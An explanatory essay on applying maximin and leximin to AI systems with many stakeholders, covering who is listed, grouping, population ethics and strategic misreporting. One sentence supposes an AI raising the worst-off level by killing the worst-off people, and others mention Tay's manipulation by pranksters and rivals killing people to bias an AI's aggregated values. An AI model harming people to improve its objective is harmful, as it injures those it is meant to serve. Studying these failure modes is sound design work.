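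Under maximin, scaling down a stakeholder's utilities to give it less weight can instead give it priority. If a hen's utility is 50 and a designer divides it by 100 because hens matter less than people, the hen is listed at 0.5 and may become the worst-off entry. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) makes the same point about leximin, under which an agent with scaled-down utilities gets "predominant importance".

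### From users to AI systems

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the design of an AI that follows society's views into three decisions: whose views to include (standing), how to find out what they are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Maximin is a rule only for aggregation. Baum argues that designers can't leave the decisions to the AI or to a vote, because somebody must first decide who votes. Women in the United States, for example, first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

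Baum writes mainly about ethical views, whereas maximin requires utilities, which makes it easier to decide whether to include some individuals. A toddler has no view about how to run a household, but being cold still lowers the toddler's utility.

The shortest list contains only the AI's users. Even their interests can conflict seriously. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) describes a home robot that serves two parents, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. A list of users can also leave out most of the people at risk. An AI that advises an army platoon may learn only from the lieutenant and sergeants, although its advice also affects their soldiers, a few hundred enemy soldiers and a few thousand civilians. One reader replied that a limited system can reasonably serve whoever bought it, and that the list matters most for an AI that could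 reshape the world.

A designer could instead list everyone the AI affects. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, expects the worst failures when the people affected are not those who build, sell, regulate or use the system. Baum gives the example of a driverless car that can save either time or energy. Its programming can change its energy efficiency by 13%, and a car that learns only from its occupants may drive faster and leave everyone else worse off. But maximin makes this list hard to use, because if the car's emissions do even slight harm to the worst-off person in the world, that person's interests determine how fast it drives.

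Listing all living humans removes the need to decide who is affected. It also includes the quarter of humanity under 15, who usually cannot vote. LaCroix warns that as the list grows, the set of preferences that everyone on it shares quickly shrinks to almost nothing.

Future people are a harder case. Baum warns that if a designer leaves them out, the AI may let the present generation use up resources and pollute the planet. If the designer includes them, their enormous numbers could outweigh everyone alive today under the sum rule. Maximin gives no weight to numbers, but among so many lives, somebody will almost certainly be in a terrible position whatever the AI does.

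Baum also considers robots that manage livestock. If they learn only from humans, they may continue or worsen the cruelty of factory farms. If they also learn from the animals, they may find kinder methods or conclude that the farm should free the animals. Maximin makes the robots more likely to favor freeing them, because a single miserable hen can be the worst-off individual on the list, however many people depend on the farm.

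AI systems might deserve standing as well. Baum worries that they could outvote humanity because anyone can copy them in huge numbers, yet that denying them a vote for this reason would resemble apartheid. Maximin avoids this dilemma because it ignores how many copies exist. But under maximin, one AI in a bad enough state could matter more than all of humanity.

Animals and future people can't report their own utilities, so Baum suggests that someone may have to speak for them. Under maximin this gives the representative great power, and those represented can't confirm that the reported utilities are right.

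### Individuals or groups

Designers often list groups instead of individuals. Consider an AI that sets the heating for four tenants. Farah and Gus live downstairs, and Hana and Ivo live upstairs. Gus and Hana are the two older tenants.

| | Farah | Gus | Hana | Ivo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule P | 10 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Schedule Q | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If each group's utility is its members' average, the choice depends on how the designer groups them.

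| Entries on the list | Utilities under P | Utilities under Q | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four individuals | 10, 2, 6, 6 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | Q |
| Downstairs and upstairs | 6, 6 | 5, 5 | P |
| Older and younger tenants | 4, 8 | 5, 5 | Q |
| The whole building | 6 | 5 | P |

Grouping by floor hides Gus's low utility, because Farah's 10 makes up for his 2, while grouping by age partly reveals it. Putting everyone in a single group turns maximin into the sum rule, so a designer who chooses the size of the groups also decides how egalitarian the AI will be. Baum compares the problem to gerrymandering, in which politicians draw voting districts to favour their own party.

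Listing individuals avoids this problem but requires good data about each of them. Suppose a thousand people are equally well off, and the AI's estimate of each person's utility has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate will be about 3.2 too low on average, and the AI will prioritize the person whose utility it has underestimated most. If it lists ten groups of a hundred, the errors largely cancel within each group, and the lowest group average will be only about 0.15 too low. Grouping also reduces the number of possible vetoes, because one objector has little effect on a group's average.

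One compromise is to list individuals but move each estimate towards the average for similar people when data are scarce. This prevents many false alarms but makes the AI slow to detect someone like Gus, who really is worse off than his neighbour. Brodkey and colleagues describe a 2024 method that predicts a new group's preferences from a few examples, but somebody still has to define the group. Even if an algorithm clusters the annotators, somebody has to choose how many clusters it forms.

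*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that the harm to minorities begins when developers construct the training objective, and recommends audits before release. An auditor could repeat the calculation with several reasonable groupings, as in the table. If the choice changes, the developer should have to defend its grouping.

### Beings who cannot be helped

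Suppose a hospital AI has 1,001 patients on its list, one of whom is in a very bad state, with a utility of −5. The AI can provide ordinary care or spend most of the budget on a programme for that patient.

| Action | Patient, if beyond help | Patient, if the programme helps slightly | Each other patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary care | −5 | −5 | 20 |
| Expensive programme | −5 | −4.9 | 3 |

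If the patient is beyond help, the lowest utility is −5 either way, so maximin ranks both options equally. It gives the same rank to any other action that leaves nobody below −5, even one that reduces all the other patients to −4. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the next-lowest utility, which favors ordinary care.

If the programme can raise the patient to −4.9, both rules require it, and a thousand people lose 17 each so that one can gain 0.1. A small medical advance could therefore leave the thousand much worse off than if the patient were completely beyond help. A small error could do the same damage. If the AI wrongly estimates that the programme would raise an untreatable patient to −4.99, the tie disappears and leximin requires the programme.

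The economist Kenneth Arrow raised a similar problem in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973). He imagines medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, at a cost that reduces everyone else to poverty. Arrow rejects Rawls's answer that the better-off and the worst-off gain together in practice. He points out that a government can cut both welfare payments and taxes on high incomes. He adds that if Rawls's answer were true, maximin and the sum rule would recommend the same policies. This is a strong reply, because the claim Rawls uses to defend maximin would also remove the reason to prefer it to the sum rule.

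Measuring gains from a baseline prevents the worst result. If ordinary care is the baseline, the programme makes the other patients lose 17 each, so maximin rejects it. But a patient beyond help gains 0 from every action, so under plain maximin no action can beat inaction, however much it helps everyone else. Listing anyone the decision does not affect causes the same problem. If a designer lists all of humanity for a decision about one district's buses, inaction ties with every route that harms nobody. Leximin breaks these ties in favour of acting.

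### When the action decides who exists

Some decisions, such as those about fertility treatment or climate policy, affect who will be born. Suppose three people have lifetime well-being of 8, 9 and 10, where anything above 0 is a life worth living. An action would add a fourth person at 6 without affecting the others. The lowest level would fall from 8 to 6, so maximin over everyone who will exist ranks the action below not acting, even though it would harm nobody and the new person would have a good life.

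The rule can also give bad lives no weight. If someone is already at −3, adding another person at −2 leaves the minimum unchanged. Walter Bossert proposed this version of maximin in 1990. Zuber points out the further problem that it ranks a world with only one person, at 80, above a world of ten billion people in which even one is at 79.

The list must also keep people who have died. If it covered only those alive at the end, an AI could raise the minimum by killing the worst-off. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, describes a related danger in which one country builds an AI that follows the values of all living humans, and a rival then kills that country's people so that the AI will follow the rival's values instead.

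In *Leximin population ethics*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1996) analyse a rule that uses a critical level, the utility level at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. To compare populations of different sizes, we add imaginary people at the critical level to the smaller one until the sizes match, and then apply leximin. With a critical level of 5, the example becomes a choice between 5, 8, 9, 10 and 6, 8, 9, 10, so adding the person at 6 is now an improvement.

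This solution has serious drawbacks. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) notes that adding one person just below the critical level makes things worse, however many people we add above it at the same time. Zuber also objects that ten billion people at utility 100 would count as worse than ten billion and one people at 5.01. This is because we must add one imaginary person at 5 to the first population to make the two equal in size, and that person becomes its worst-off member.

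Changing the critical level only changes which of these problems is worse. If we lower it to 0, the larger population ranks higher even when its members' lives are barely worth living. If we raise it, a large, happy society just below the critical level ranks lower than a single person at it. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) describes this result for rules that add up well-being, and it also holds for critical-level leximin.

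Zuber's own proposal multiplies the lowest well-being, when it is positive, by a factor that grows with the population. If the factor is the number of people, the original three score 3 × 8 = 24 and the four score 4 × 6 = 24, so adding the fourth person is neutral. But with that factor, a large enough population with lives barely worth living scores higher than any smaller, flourishing one, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Zuber proves that the rule avoids this only if the factor has an upper limit. With factors of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 for one to four people, approaching a limit of 2, the original three score 14 and the four score 11.25. Adding a person with a good life lowers the score again, and Zuber shows that no choice of factors prevents this in every case.

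A rule that only gives extra weight to the worse-off can have similar problems. Suppose people are ranked from worst-off to best-off, and each person gets 10% less weight than the one before. In a population of a hundred, the worst-off person then has about 34,000 times the weight of the best-off. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* proves that as the background population grows, such a rule comes to behave like critical-level leximin. The critical level is the highest well-being anyone already has, so adding almost anyone can make the world worse.

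A designer could instead count only people who will exist whatever the AI does. Adding the person at 6 is then neutral, because only the original three are on the list. But adding someone whose life is pure misery is neutral too. Major policies also change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations almost nobody alive under one policy would have existed under another. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. An AI with this list could ruin the distant future without making any listed person worse off.

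The list of stakeholders can determine who comes to exist. Baum imagines that most people would rather stay human than become technologically enhanced "posthumans". In that case, posthumans might come to exist only if the designer lists them before there are any.

### What people gain by seeming worse off

People have a reason to misreport their utilities under most rules, but maximin changes which lies benefit them. Suppose an AI divides 12 hours of a robot's help between two people. Each person gains 1 unit of utility per hour of help, and the second person reports this honestly.

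| What the first person says an hour is worth | First person's hours under maximin | First person's hours under the sum rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 1 (the truth) | 6 | Any number |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 0 |

A person can get more hours of help under the sum rule by exaggerating how much each hour benefits them, and under maximin by understating it. If both people report 0.1, they again get 6 hours each, but the AI no longer knows how much an hour is worth to either of them.

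Research on AI systems with several users has mostly studied the sum of users' utilities. In an assistance game, a robot serves a person whose goals it has to learn. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) extend this to several people in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. They mention maximin as a possible goal, but in their detailed proposal the robot maximises the sum. In one test, two people each demonstrated a route across a small grid, and the robot learned from both. One of them did best by demonstrating honestly when the two had similar tastes, but did better by taking a misleading route when their tastes differed.

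*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up with the same main title, explains that people act as if their likes and dislikes were stronger than they are, to pull the robot's compromise towards them. A computer can quickly work out the best deception, so the complexity of the problem doesn't prevent manipulation. The paper also discusses Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that pranksters trained to make racist comments within 24 hours in 2016.

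Both papers apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. If there are more than two possible outcomes and no restrictions on people's preferences, only three kinds of rule give everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do: rules that let one person choose, rules that limit the choice to two outcomes, and rules that draw lots between rules of the first two kinds. The theorem covers every way of combining preferences, so switching from summing utilities to maximin doesn't avoid it.

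The proposed remedy is to learn from actions that matter to people in their own right. Someone who does a real job badly to mislead the robot also has to live with the result. The follow-up considers three people voting on three options. If the vote affects only what the robot does, a third of the possible preferences give a voter a reason to lie. If voters care as much about the direct result of their own choice as about what the robot does, the share falls to a ninth. When the direct result matters enough, no voter gains by lying under any rule, including maximin.

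But honest work reveals what people prefer, not how well off they are. The first paper's detailed model puts people's utilities on a common scale by assuming that each person's utilities add up to the same total. Under maximin, an assumption like this can determine who counts as worst off.

Other defences fit the sum rule better than maximin. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) aims to maximise average welfare using training methods under which no annotator gains by misreporting. Wojtowicz and colleagues mention an approximate solution that takes the median of separate estimates. An extreme report that could set the minimum by itself would hardly change the median.

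*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) uses payments to discourage groups from misreporting their preferences. In its experiments, misreporting could get a group a model it liked better, but the payments cancelled the advantage, so groups could do no better than to report honestly. Under maximin, the worst-off person might have to pay, even though the rule is supposed to help that person.

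Economists have studied lying under maximin in simpler problems. *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations* (2022) proves that every method of dividing items that maximises the lowest utility is "obviously manipulable", even with three people and four items, meaning that some lie has a better best case or a better worst case than telling the truth. The result holds even though each person's values for the items must add up to 1, so putting everyone on the same scale does not solve the problem.

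People can also gain by hiding preferences they share with others. In a case similar to one in *Fair mixing* (2017), an AI uses a lottery to choose the evening film for three people. Jo likes comedies and westerns, Kit likes only westerns, and Lou likes only musicals. Leximin gives westerns and musicals a 1/2 chance each, because a western pleases both Jo and Kit. If Jo denies liking westerns, each type of film gets a 1/3 chance. Jo's chance of enjoying the film then rises from 1/2 to 2/3, while Kit's and Lou's chances fall to 1/3.

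The AI can remove this incentive by keeping Jo out of the room during westerns, which would leave Jo with only a 1/3 chance. *Truthful Cake Sharing* (2021) proves that leximin gives nobody a reason to lie in a related setting, where people share part of a resource and the organiser can block them from parts they claim not to want. Blocking people works for films but not for a reservoir or a change in the climate, because nobody can opt out of those.

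How the AI lists people also affects what they get. Gus gets 2 when the AI groups him with Farah and 5 when it lists him separately, so he has an incentive to ask for his own entry. Farah gets 10 only while the AI treats their floor as one stakeholder, so she has an incentive to oppose him. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) finds a similar incentive in the selection of citizens' panels. When leximin sets volunteers' chances of selection, some can improve their chances by misreporting their characteristics.

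Designers can manipulate the list too. Baum's 2024 paper describes how they might include only their allies, draw groups to suit themselves or ask loaded questions. Someone could also mass-produce AI systems to win a vote. Under maximin, anyone who wants to block an action only has to find or build one being that would be worse off under it than anyone would be under the alternative.
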